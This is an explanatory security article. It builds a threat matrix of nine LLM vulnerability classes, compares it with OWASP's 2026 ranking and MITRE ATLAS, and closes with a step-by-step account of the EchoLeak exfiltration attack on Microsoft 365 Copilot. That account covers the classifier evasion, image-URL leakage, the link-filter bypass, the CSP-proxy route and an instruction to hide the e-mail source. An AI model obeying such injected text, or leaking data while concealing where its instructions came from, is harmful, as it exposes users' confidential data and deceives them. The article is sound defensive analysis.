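# A threat matrix for LLM vulnerabilities and the fastest mitigation for each class

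## The nine vulnerability classes and how a threat matrix is laid out

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a given text continues. An LLM application is software that gives input to an LLM and passes its output to people or other programs. Examples include a chatbot on a bank's website, a tool that summarises e-mail, and an agent that edits code. These applications can fail in all the ways ordinary software does, and also in ways it does not. A security team with limited time has to decide which failure to deal with first.

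A threat matrix is a table with one row for each class of vulnerability and columns for how it enters the system, what it damages, how likely it is and what mitigates it. The nine classes are prompt injection, poisoning, hallucination, over-reliance, excessive agency, improper output handling, denial of service, supply-chain compromise and zero-trust breaks.

### One request through a simple application

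Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers employees' questions about travel expenses. The names in parentheses mark the system's trust boundaries, where data or requests pass from a less trusted part to a more trusted one.

```
                         outside suppliers
                                 |
                             (supply)
                                 v
employee --(input)--> application --> model --(display)--> browser --> employee
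                           ^            ^
                      (retrieval)    (tool)
                           |            v
                    document store   ledger, e-mail
```

An employee logs in and asks whether the company will refund a hotel bill from Lisbon. The question crosses the input boundary. The application then searches a store of documents (the travel policy, old claims, invoices e-mailed by hotels) and copies out the passages that best match the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The hotel wrote the invoice and nobody at the company has vouched for its text, but that text now crosses the retrieval boundary along with the other passages.

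Next the application builds one prompt from the system instructions (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the retrieved passages, the employee's question and a description of the tools the model may call. The model replies with text. If the text is formatted as a tool request, the application carries it out, for instance by looking up the claim in the expenses ledger or e-mailing the finance department. Data crosses the tool boundary in both directions, since the ledger's reply goes into the next prompt. The finished answer crosses the display boundary into the employee's browser, which turns it into a page with links and images, and the employee files the claim or drops it. Material crossed the supply boundary much earlier, when the developer downloaded software packages, chose a model trained by another company and connected a hosted e-mail service.

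The weakness comes from joining instructions and data. With a database, a programmer who expects a name from a web form can write a parameterised query, which sends the command and the name separately, so the database treats whatever a visitor types as a name. A language model instead receives a single string from the application. Software cuts the string into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model computes each next token from all the tokens before it. According to Cyron Intel's *The OWASP LLM Top 10, Explained*, system instructions, user message and retrieved document all arrive with equal standing. This slightly overstates the problem, since developers mark off the system instructions and train models to give them more weight. But that weighting is only learned in training, and an invoice with the right wording can sometimes override it.

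Infosecurity Magazine's *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them* contrasts this with SQL injection, the classic database attack. SQL injection exploits a syntax flaw that parameterised queries fix. Prompt injection exploits the model's intended function of following plain language, so a defender can offer only statistical assurance. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, observe that older web security surveys generally assume predictable processing and clear trust boundaries. The expenses assistant still has boundaries, but nothing at the retrieval boundary reliably distinguishes instructions from facts.

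### The nine classes

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its developer did not intend. It is direct when the attacker types it in at the input boundary, and indirect when it arrives in a document, e-mail or web page. In the expenses assistant, indirect injection enters through retrieval or a tool's reply. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of threats to LLM-based systems, gives the example of an e-mail whose hidden instruction takes effect when an assistant summarises the message for its owner.

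Poisoning means planting material in training data, a retrieval store or an assistant's memory so that later outputs change. In the diagram, it enters through the supply boundary if the target is the model's training data, or settles in the document store. It differs from injection because it persists, but the two classes overlap. The security vendor Invicti (2026) notes that the current industry definition of prompt injection has expanded to include text that persists in memory, and a planted document can both give the model an instruction immediately and skew its answers for months.

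Hallucination is fluent output that is false or unsupported. It arises inside the model, without an attacker. For example, the assistant might cite a nonexistent travel policy clause, which then crosses the display boundary looking just like a real one.

Over-reliance means acting on a model's output without checking it as carefully as its error rate requires. It is at the far right of the diagram, where the employee files the claim without reading it. The same error occurs when a program uses the answer without checking it.

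An LLM has excessive agency when it has more tools, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. This class belongs to the tool boundary. The assistant has to read the ledger, but if its connection also lets it delete entries, any injected instruction or mistake can cause it to delete them.

Improper output handling means passing model output to a browser, shell, database or other program without treating it as untrusted. It occurs at the display and tool boundaries, where output leaves the model. The simplest case is a browser running a script contained in the answer. Singh and colleagues trace this class to old, well-catalogued coding errors, such as failing to escape special characters before another program reads them.

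Denial of service covers outages, slowdowns and runaway bills caused by uncontrolled use of the model. Someone can cause it at the input boundary by sending a flood of requests or a few that each take a lot of computation. Retrieved text can also cause it, as when a web page contains instructions for the model to carry out long background tasks before it answers. Moia and colleagues list this last threat separately.

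Supply-chain compromise is harm that enters through a model, dataset, package or service obtained from someone else. It crosses the supply boundary, often before the application handles its first query, and the compromised component can run with all the application's permissions.

A zero-trust break occurs when one component accepts another's request because of the sender's position or an earlier login, without checking the request itself. The term comes from "zero trust", the principle that no request should be accepted just because of where it comes from. The break can occur wherever two components communicate, even if the model works correctly. For example, the ledger might accept anything from the assistant's server, or accept a stolen access token issued a year ago.

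A single incident can involve several classes. For example, an invoice contains an injected instruction, the e-mail tool has more permissions than it needs, and the mail server doesn't check the request because it comes from inside. It helps to record such an incident in all three rows, since each has a different fix.

### The columns

In the matrix, seven columns follow the name of the class. The right-hand side of this table shows an example row for indirect prompt injection in the expenses assistant, with illustrative judgements.

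| Column | What goes into it | Indirect prompt injection by invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | The boundary that the trouble crosses | Retrieval: an invoice with hidden text |
| Harm | The kind of damage | Employees' bank details leave the company |
| Likelihood | How often to expect it | High: anyone who can send an invoice can try |
| Impact | The size of the damage if it happens | High: the store holds every past claim |
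| Fastest mitigation | The soonest control that measurably helps | Restrict the e-mail tool to company addresses |
| Durable fix | The slower change of design that removes the cause or permanently limits the harm | Let one model read invoices without tools, and pass on only dates and amounts in a fixed format |
| Residual risk | What can still go wrong | False text on screen; a misleading e-mail to the finance department |

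Harm and impact are separate because harm is the type of damage and impact is its severity. Leaking bank details and leaking the canteen menu are the same type of harm, but leaking bank details has a greater impact.

Likelihood covers two different quantities. For an attack, it combines how often somebody tries with how often the attempt succeeds. For an ordinary hallucination, which nobody tries to cause, it is the model's error rate on that kind of question multiplied by the number of questions. Common scoring methods suit attacks better. For example, the OWASP Risk Rating factors set out by Moia and colleagues include the attacker's skill and motive. A hallucination such as a made-up policy clause has no attacker, so a team that applies the method to all nine rows must first decide how to score those factors.

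The fastest mitigation is the control that the team running the application can put in place soonest, without retraining the model, and that measurably cuts likelihood or impact. The time runs from the decision to use the control until it protects every user, so it includes testing and approval. A supplier's patch qualifies only once it has been released, because the team doesn't control the release date. Measurement matters most for quick remedies. For example, a sentence in the system instructions that tells the model to ignore orders in invoices takes five minutes to write, but it counts as a mitigation only if the team tests the same set of invoices containing malicious orders before and after the change and fewer of them succeed.

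The most effective control is the one that leaves the least risk, however long it takes. In the invoice example, that is probably the redesign, which may take weeks. The e-mail restriction takes an hour and blocks the route by which the data would have left, but it doesn't stop the model from following the invoice's instructions. Sometimes one control is both the fastest and the most effective. Deleting a tool that nobody uses, for example, takes minutes and permanently removes that tool's risk. When the two controls differ, listing them in separate columns keeps readers from mistaking a quick block for a fix to the underlying problem.

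### Three published layouts

The best-known list of LLM risks comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes security guidance. OWASP (2026) explains ten risks, gives attack scenarios and mitigations for each, and ranks them using practitioners' votes and incident records. As a table, the list would have a row for each risk class and columns for the controls, which is the layout closest to the nine-row matrix. This layout is useful because each row gives a team something it can do, but it does not sort the controls by how soon the team could have them in place.

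A related layout lists things to protect instead of vulnerability classes. Zeltser's *Making Sense of Security for AI* describes the AI Defense Matrix, which he wrote with Sounil Yu. It maps eight kinds of asset, including models, training data and the identities of AI agents, against six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The matrix is good for finding assets that nobody is responsible for, but prompt injection would fall under several of its rows.

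The second layout follows the stages of an attack. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), modelled on its older ATT&CK matrix for ordinary networks. The columns are tactics, meaning the attacker's goals at each stage, in order from reconnaissance to impact. Each column lists techniques, the ways to achieve that goal. According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, release 2026.05, dated 27 May 2026, has 16 tactics, about 101 techniques (some 170 with their sub-techniques) and 57 case studies. These figures go out of date quickly because MITRE has moved to monthly releases, as *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports. The paper also describes a new filter that separates mature threats from emerging ones, which helps when filling in a likelihood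 column.

ATLAS takes fourteen of its tactics from ATT&CK and adds two. AI Model Access covers how close the attacker gets to the model, from sending it queries to holding its internal parameters. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as building a copy of the model to practise on. According to CyberDefenders' guide, ATT&CK does not cover attacks on the model itself, but that gap has since narrowed. Version 20 of ATT&CK, which MITRE published on 13 October 2026, added prompt injection and data theft through AI agents, according to *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), a report for a Japanese security news site.

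The ATLAS matrix breaks the booby-trapped invoice attack into steps. The attacker prepares the text (Resource Development), gets it into the document store (Initial Access), has the assistant obey it (Execution) and collects the bank details (Exfiltration). A defender can ask at each step whether any log would show it. Several of the nine classes also have names similar to techniques in the data file from MITRE (2026), such as AI Supply Chain Compromise, Poison Training Data and Denial of AI Service. But because the matrix is organized by attacker steps, it has no natural column for an employee's mistake in trusting a wrong answer. ATLAS also includes mitigations, 35 by EC-Council's count, but it is arranged by the order of an attack rather than by how soon a defender can act.

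The third layout, from the review by Moia and colleagues, includes the phases of a system's life. They started with 2,217 search results and ended with 198 works that propose attacks or defences, from which they drew 52 threats and 47 mitigation techniques. Their mitigation table has a row for each technique and columns for six phases: planning, system development, data engineering, model development, integration and operation. Further columns show which design choices each technique affects in six use cases. Three use cases involve building (creating a foundation model, fine-tuning one, preparing a document store) and three involve running a system (chatbot, integrated application, agent).

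The phases help narrow the options for the "fastest" column. Cleaning training data belongs to the data engineering phase, so a team that rents a finished model cannot do it. Nineteen of the 47 techniques are marked only under operation, including limits on resource use, minimum permissions, output checks and human approval of risky actions. But the nineteen also include controls that are slow to implement, such as shielding hardware against electromagnetic leaks.

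Which threats apply depends on the use case. Moia and colleagues list remote code execution, in which the attacker gets the system to run commands, as a threat to integrated applications and agents but not to plain chatbots. The scores also depend on deployment. On the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs to 10, they give impersonating a user 6.4 for a cloud application and 5.0 for a chatbot on the user's own device, where the attacker needs the device or malware on it. They scored every threat on both CVSS and the OWASP Risk Rating. Six threats fell in the top band, "critical", under OWASP, and none did under CVSS. They call their scores reference points rather than exact measurements, which seems right. Their threat lists, like the ATLAS matrix, start from an adversary and have no row for ordinary hallucination or over-reliance.

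A fourth scheme, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), is a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It classifies attacks by life-cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to NIST (2026), the draft concentrates on agents and is open for comment until 18 December 2026.

A matrix that sets vulnerability classes against controls is the right layout for deciding what to fix first, because teams spend their hours implementing controls. ATLAS is a good source for the entry-point column and for planning tests, and the phases in *LLM in the Middle* help separate the fastest mitigation from the durable fix.

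### How the nine classes match OWASP's ten categories

OWASP's list for 2026, as SC Media gives it, has ten categories. Six have close counterparts among the nine classes: prompt injection, improper output handling, excessive agency, supply chain, data and model poisoning, and unbounded consumption, which is OWASP's name for denial of service and runaway costs. Misinformation corresponds to both hallucination and over-reliance. Sensitive information disclosure, hidden context exposure, and vector and embedding weaknesses have no row of their own in the matrix. Embeddings are the numerical codes a document store uses to find passages of similar meaning.

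| Class | Closest OWASP category, 2026 | Other categories it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Prompt injection | Sensitive information disclosure; hidden context exposure |
| Poisoning | Data and model poisoning | Vector and embedding weaknesses |
| Hallucination | Misinformation | None |
| Over-reliance | Misinformation | None |
| Excessive agency | Excessive agency | Sensitive information disclosure |
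| Improper output handling | Improper output handling | Sensitive information disclosure |
| Denial of service | Unbounded consumption | None |
| Supply-chain compromise | Supply chain | Data and model poisoning |
| Zero-trust break | None | Excessive agency; vector and embedding weaknesses; hidden context exposure |

Over-reliance once had its own category. Glacis' *Frameworks April 2026* (2026), a vendor's page that keeps the numbering of the 2023 list, still shows it in ninth place and defines it as trusting output without verification. The 2025 edition gave ninth place to misinformation, which covers both hallucination and over-reliance, according to Ecosyste.ms' summary. The 2026 edition keeps the merger, and SC Media's account of it connects misinformation with poor human decisions. The merger makes sense because a false answer does little damage if nobody acts on it. The matrix keeps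 misinformation and over-reliance separate because different people fix them. A developer can make the assistant quote the policy clause it relies on, but whether anybody reads the clause before paying out depends on a manager, a procedure and the time it allows.

Zero-trust breaks have no row in the OWASP list because the list ranks risks in model behaviour, as CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* describes it. A server that accepts a stolen token would also accept it if a payroll program had held it. When Moia and colleagues matched threats to the 2025 list for their cloud application, they left the OWASP cell blank beside user impersonation, a spoofed server and a malicious insider. The nearest OWASP heading is privilege abuse, in a separate December 2025 list for AI agents. Zeltser's grid has a row for agent identities.

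This class partly overlaps with excessive agency, which Singh and colleagues map to missing authorisation and missing authentication. The two remain distinct in practice because an assistant may hold exactly the permissions it needs, yet the ledger may not show that somebody else is using them.

That leaves sensitive information disclosure, which is second in OWASP's order but absent from the nine. It can go into the harm column because several different failures lead to it. Bank details may leave the expenses assistant through an injected instruction, a careless display of output, a compromised package or a stolen token, and the team could not tell from a row labelled "disclosure" which of these to repair. Singh and colleagues' mapping also places the same underlying weakness, exposure of sensitive information, under more than one risk. Hidden context exposure, the leaking of system instructions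 and tool descriptions, is the same kind of harm. SC Media reports that OWASP advises assuming that outsiders can discover such text, keeping passwords out of it and never using it as the only control on who may do what.

The one case that fits this arrangement awkwardly is a model memorising personal data from its training and repeating it to an ordinary user, because this involves no attacker and no faulty component on the diagram. Moia and colleagues score this leak at 6.5 on CVSS. The defences they recommend include cleaning the training data and protecting privacy during training, neither of which is quick. A team that rents a general model and keeps its own records in the document store can leave the leak in the harm column, but a team that fine-tunes a model on customer files should give it a tenth row.

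## The 2026 OWASP ranking of practitioner votes against incident records

Most companies have had too few failures to fill in the likelihood column from their own experience, so they need outside evidence. The OWASP list used to rest entirely on votes by practitioners, the people who build, attack and defend LLM applications. For the edition released in early August 2026, OWASP also sorted thousands of incident records. The votes and records match closely on some categories but differ widely on prompt injection and misinformation.

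### How the project combined votes and records

Steve Wilson, who founded the project, explained the new step to the security company ReversingLabs. The project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm done by AI, then built classifiers to read each record and assign it to a category. About 14% of the records lacked enough detail to sort, which left 6,639. Wilson said this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence the ranking.

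The word "incident" here covers entries from two kinds of database. Vulnerability databases usually record flaws that somebody found in a product, whether or not anyone exploited them, while harm databases record events that hurt somebody. The mix affects which problems appear in the records, because a chatbot's false medical advice will hardly ever be in a vulnerability database, and an unexploited flaw in a model server will hardly ever be in a harm database.

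Practitioner votes carry 75% of the weight and incident records 25%. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the project leads chose this split because they regard the list as a consensus product and did not want one noisy year of data to overturn practitioners' judgement. The records can still move an entry. If practitioners ranked a category ninth and the records ranked it first, the weighted average would be 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 1 = 7, two places higher than the vote alone.

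Miessler had earlier objected, in *OWASP Top 10 lists are art not science*, that the companies supplying data for OWASP lists mostly find the flaws that their business and training lead them to look for. The 2026 project avoided that bias by using public databases, but these have their own biases.

Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives the full ranking with the changes since the previous edition.

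| 2026 rank | Category | 2025 rank | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | None |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | None |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | Up 3 |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Down 1 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Down 1 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Up 4 |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Up 2 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | Down 1 |
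| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Down 1 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Down 5 |

Unbounded consumption climbed the most, although Invicti says excessive agency did. Help Net Security attributes unbounded consumption's climb to practitioners, who now worry more about exhausted resources and runaway costs. Excessive agency rose because votes and records both supported a higher rank. In the project's announcement, OWASP (2026) quotes Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, who sees the clearest agreement between votes and records on this entry. *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column by the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, notes that the entry's text gained little new material and takes its rise as a sign that a problem people had foreseen has now appeared in practice.

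One dissenter, the software executive Larry Maccherone, told ReversingLabs that restricting an agent also restricts its ability to find and repair its own security gaps. His argument concerns the remedy and does not address how often excessive permissions lead to damage, which a likelihood score is based on.

Falls in the ranking are harder to interpret than climbs because rank is relative, so a category can drop while its risk stays the same or grows. Improper output handling fell five places even though OWASP widened it to cover text that takes control of a terminal window and programs that automatically fetch links in a model's answer. A team that lowered its own score for output handling because of this fall would be misreading the list.

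### Why prompt injection has so few recorded incidents

Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on incident records alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

A weighted average of ranks cannot explain why prompt injection stayed in first place. With a vote rank of 1 and an incident rank of 11 at best, it would average at least 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure would overtake it with an average of 2 if it ranked second in both votes and incidents. So either the calculation used vote scores instead of ranks, and prompt injection had a very large lead in those scores, or the project leads made an allowance for it. ReversingLabs' account favours the first reading because it describes the weighting as settling every place. Invicti's favours the second because it gives OWASP's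 explanation of the low incident count as the main reason prompt injection kept the top spot. Under either reading, the incident records alone do not support first place.

OWASP attributes the low count of injection incidents to a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine). Commentators have repeated this as established fact. Invicti treats the low count as a measure of defensive spending, and *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), from the Swiss security site DCOD, credits companies' preventive filters. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the low count alone cannot confirm it.

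The number of records equals the number of attempted attacks multiplied by the share that succeed, the share of successes that become public, and the share of public cases that somebody files under prompt injection. If any one of these is small, the total is small. The figures below are invented to show this.

| Explanation | Attempts | Succeed | Become public | Filed as injection | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
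| Good defences | 100,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 100% | 10 |
| Few attackers | 200 | 50% | 10% | 100% | 10 |
| Poor reporting | 20,000 | 50% | 0.1% | 100% | 10 |
| Filing under another category | 2,000 | 50% | 10% | 10% | 10 |

Logs of blocked requests would help to distinguish the effect of good defences from a lack of attackers. If ordinary business assistants receive thousands of malicious instructions a year, attackers are not scarce. Testers could then check whether defences stop them by running the same set of attacks on two copies of an application, one with its defences switched off. If far more attacks succeeded on the undefended copy, that would support OWASP's explanation.

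Comparing companies would further test OWASP's explanation that mature teams' defences keep the incident count low. If it is right, companies with weak defences should still suffer many incidents. Plenty of companies have connected an assistant to their e-mail without a mature security team, so the databases should contain many of their failures unless nobody notices or reports them.

Poor reporting almost certainly plays some part. If the expenses assistant obeys an instruction in an invoice, the company has no product to publish a warning about, and it may have no log showing what happened. Public catalogues were incomplete long before LLMs. In *SQLi Disclosures and the Last Five Years (Transparent Statistics)*, Jericho (2015) criticised an article that announced a surge in SQL injection based on such counts, noting that CVE, the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, is not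 guaranteed to cover every disclosure. To estimate the missing share for prompt injection, researchers could ask firms that investigate breaches how many cases they handled in confidence and compare the answer with the public record. A legal duty to report would be better still, but Constantin (2026) notes in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* that Europe's newest one, which took effect on 11 September 2026, is aimed at other problems.

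Two further points weaken the case for the defence effect. Companies also work hard to prevent data leaks, yet leaks are about as prominent in the incident records as in the vote. Wilson told ReversingLabs that prompt injection has turned out to be unavoidable and that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models learn to detect them. If he is right, defences that try to recognise malicious text cannot be the main reason for the low count.

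Defences could still be reducing the number of reported incidents in a different way. An injected instruction may steer the model, but controls around the model may deny it permission to do anything harmful, which leaves no incident to report. A team with such controls can lower its impact score for prompt injection. The public count shouldn't reassure a team without them, because it may reflect other companies' precautions.

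### Incidents that belong to several rows

Some evidence supports the last explanation in the table, that incidents are filed under another category. According to DCOD, OWASP arranges its ten categories in three rings. The outer ring holds the entry points: prompt injection, supply chain and poisoning. The middle ring holds weaknesses that spread the problem or make it worse, such as excessive agency and improper output handling. The centre holds the outcomes: disclosure, unbounded consumption and misinformation.

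One attack can fall under all three categories. The Japanese column quotes an example from the 2026 entry on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a support ticket or a similar channel that the company trusts. The assistant reads the ticket and uses its owner's permissions to copy out a database that the attacker could not open directly. The entry point is prompt injection, the permissions may amount to excessive agency, and the outcome is disclosure. Whoever writes the incident report knows the outcome for certain but may never learn about the ticket. If OWASP's classifiers gave each record one category based on the main thing it described, they would have filed many injections under disclosure.

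*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) allows a partial check. It uses GitHub Security Advisories, notices on the code-hosting site that describe a flaw in a software package and list the affected versions. The researchers searched advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for LLM-related terms and found 295, affecting 133 packages. After reading every package's documentation, they excluded 33 packages that had little to do with LLMs, then randomly sampled 100 of the remaining 260 advisories.

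Two of the researchers independently assigned each of the 100 to one or more categories in OWASP's 2025 edition. Before they discussed their differences, their agreement was 0.76 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| OWASP category, 2025 | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 |
| Excessive agency | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 |
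| Unbounded consumption | 17 |
| Improper output handling | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 |
| System prompt leakage | 0 |
| Misinformation | 0 |

The counts add up to 136 because 37 advisories received more than one label. Only supply chain's lead is secure. In a sample of this size, chance could easily reorder the four categories with counts between 17 and 20.

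Prompt injection ranks third here but would miss the top ten in OWASP's records. Overlapping labels may be one reason. At least 12 of the 18 prompt injection advisories are also labeled as improper output handling, excessive agency, or both, since ten have each label and only eight advisories in the whole sample have both. Shifat and colleagues describe a typical sequence in which an attacker's text influences what the model writes in a tool request, the application fails to check the request, and the tool runs it as a command. Someone who had to choose one label for such a case could defend any of the three.

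This makes it plausible that misfiling is a large part of the explanation, but does not prove it. The two projects used different material, and OWASP's classifiers may have made other kinds of mistake. OWASP could settle much of the question in a few days by having two people check each of a few hundred records from the disclosure and excessive agency categories for an injected instruction.

A team that records an incident in several rows of its own matrix should count it only once in the total, in the row for its entry point. Adding the rows together would count the same loss two or three times.

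### Familiar coding errors in new places

GitHub's advisories also carry labels from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue of coding errors. Shifat and colleagues found 99 CWE entries among the 295 advisories and no new type of code-level weakness specific to LLMs. Code injection was the most common, with 24 cases, while command injection and unsafe deserialization had 22 each. In unsafe deserialization, a program rebuilds an object from untrusted data and may run code hidden in it.

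The finding is useful to security teams because their existing code scanners and review habits still apply. It is a little weaker than it sounds, though, because an advisory describes a defect that a developer can repair in a particular package, and whoever writes one picks a label from a catalogue of known errors. A failure caused by the model following the wrong text, rather than by faulty code, would rarely lead to an advisory.

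The CWE label also leaves out how an attacker reaches the error. An advisory for spacy-llm, a package that connects language models to text-processing software, is correctly labeled as code injection. But the attack runs through a prompt template, and a team that filters advisories by their structured fields alone won't see that an LLM is involved.

### Misinformation in the records

Practitioners, by contrast, ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident records. That higher ranking was enough to lift it from ninth to seventh. The GitHub sample contains no cases of misinformation.

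The sources collect different things, which explains most of this. Advisories cover defects in particular versions of a package, so nobody writes one about a false answer. But a false answer can hurt someone, and then it belongs in a database of AI harm. Shifat and colleagues warn that the zero may reflect how people report problems, and it gives no reason to call the risk low.

The vote was probably low because security practitioners spend their days on attackers, and most false answers don't involve one. According to Help Net Security, the project leads argue that false answers now harm more than gullible readers, because programs use model output to call tools, write code and approve actions. In an example from Invicti, a coding assistant reports a critical vulnerability that does not exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it.

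The records may still exaggerate misinformation's share compared with other categories, because outsiders can easily recognise a false answer once it is public. A journalist can look up a court case that a chatbot cited and find that it never took place, but cannot see an instruction hidden in a company's mailbox. Most false answers, however, never reach any database, because either a user notices the mistake or nobody does. The records therefore support the claim that misinformation causes real harm often enough to rank higher than practitioners placed it, but they can't be used to estimate how often a particular company's assistant is wrong.

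The records also cannot show how much harm is due to hallucination and how much to over-reliance, two risks that OWASP combines. A false answer usually enters a harm database only after somebody has acted on it, so most such records are evidence for both rows.

### What to put in the likelihood column

The two sources can help a team rate the likelihood of an attack as low, medium or high before it looks at its own system, but neither gives a probability. Eighteen prompt injection labels in 100 advisories do not mean an application has an 18% chance of attack, because nobody knows how many applications use the affected packages or how many attackers have tried. The sources are also not fully independent, because many GitHub advisories have CVE entries and may be among OWASP's records.

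| Class | OWASP rank, 2026 | GitHub labels per 100 | Reasonable starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 18 | High if outsiders can supply text that the model reads |
| Poisoning | 5 | 7 | Medium; the evidence is thin |
| Hallucination | 7 | 0 | The error rate in a sample of the team's own answers |
| Over-reliance | 7 | 0 | How often staff act on answers without checking |
| Excessive agency | 3 | 20 | High if the model can change or send things |
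| Improper output handling | 10 | 12 | Medium or high if output reaches a browser or shell |
| Denial of service | 6 | 17 | Medium; high for a public service without spending limits |
| Supply-chain compromise | 4 | 44 | High if the team runs open-source LLM packages itself |
| Zero-trust break | None | No label | The team's own review of who can call what |

The supply-chain figure needs the most care. Every GitHub advisory concerns a package that others can download, so this kind of source was likely to produce a large supply-chain count. A company that rents a finished assistant and installs almost nothing should start from a lower figure. The figure also includes cases that belong elsewhere in the nine-row matrix. Six of the 44 supply-chain advisories involve a critical function that does not authenticate callers, which is closer to a zero-trust break. OWASP has no category for zero-trust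 breaks, so they are absent from both sets of counts regardless of how often they happen.

A team can find known supply-chain flaws by comparing its installed packages with GitHub's advisory database, which is more precise than relying on a general estimate. But when Shifat and colleagues collected their data, about a fifth of the advisories had no fix. A team running an affected package without a fix would have needed another quick control, such as blocking outside access to the affected service.

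## Prompt injection and output handling in the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office programs. An outsider could have obtained a company's confidential data by sending an employee a single e-mail, without the employee clicking on anything. The attack combined prompt injection, which practitioners ranked first in OWASP's vote, with improper output handling. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw and built a working demonstration.

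The flaw is catalogued as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), gives it a CVSS score of 9.3 out of 10 and lists it as not exploited. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes, although both records describe a network attack that requires no login or user action. A team that copies a published score into its impact column should note whose score it is.

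### From an e-mail to a server log

Copilot answers questions by retrieving material from the employee's working environment. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the discoverers' account, lists the mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats among Copilot's sources. An outsider who cannot query Copilot can still add text to the mailbox by sending the employee an email.

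The researchers began with an e-mail that looked like ordinary business. Microsoft ran a classifier over incoming text to detect injected instructions, but the researchers worded the e-mail as a request to its human recipient, and it passed. They also made it long and covered many workplace subjects, which gave it many chances to match the employee's question, because retrieval typically works passage by passage.

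When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved part of the e-mail along with internal documents and combined them in one prompt. Following the attacker's instructions, the model picked out the most sensitive information in that prompt and wrote it into a web address in its answer. The attack was "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to follow a link, but it still depended on the employee using Copilot normally.

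A web address can carry data because the browser sends the path, the part after the server's name, to that server. The server's owner can read the path in a log, even if the server sends nothing back.

Copilot had a filter that removed outside links from answers. It recognised the usual way of writing a link in Markdown, a notation that chat programs turn into formatted text, but missed some of the alternatives. The employee would still have had to click such a link, so the researchers replaced it with an image, which a browser fetches automatically when it displays the page.

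The remaining defense was the content security policy (CSP) on Copilot's web page, which limits the sites from which the browser may load material. The policy did not list the attacker's server, but one of its more than two dozen entries covered a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any outside address on request. The browser contacted the Teams service, which passed the request on to the attacker with the data in it. The attacker's text had also told the model not to cite the e-mail, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

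The attack could reach anything in the model's context, which according to Ravia included the chat history and whatever Copilot had retrieved. This was only part of what the employee could open, but an attacker could collect more by waiting for the employee to ask more questions.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finalised its fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Reddy and Gujral (2025) add in *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public material, that some repairs began in April. Microsoft and Aim both published on 11 June 2025, although Ravia's page is dated 31 May.

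Customers could do little during the four months between report and fix. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, and Ravia writes that, to Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Switching Copilot off would have prevented it, but customers did not know they had a reason to. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* likewise states that customers need take no action on a later Copilot flaw. A company that rents a finished assistant can decide what data to connect to it, but must leave most other controls to the supplier.

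Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system. "Weaponized" is a little strong for a demonstration by researchers, and the basic method was older. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw in which a phishing e-mail led the assistant to place mailbox data in a link, which the user then had to click. That flaw was discovered in February 2024 and fixed that July. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a blog post on Ravia's account, the programmer Willison says he had seen similar leaks in a dozen products. EchoLeak was new because it needed no click and got past several recommended safeguards in a row.

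### Where injection ends and output handling begins

The injection happened when the model followed text from an outside e-mail. The output-handling failure followed when the application treated a URL written by the model as safe to display and fetch.

| Stage | Class | Guard that failed |
|---|---|---|
| The e-mail enters the prompt and the model follows it | Prompt injection | Classifier on incoming text |
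| The answer shows an outside address containing private data | Improper output handling | Link filter |
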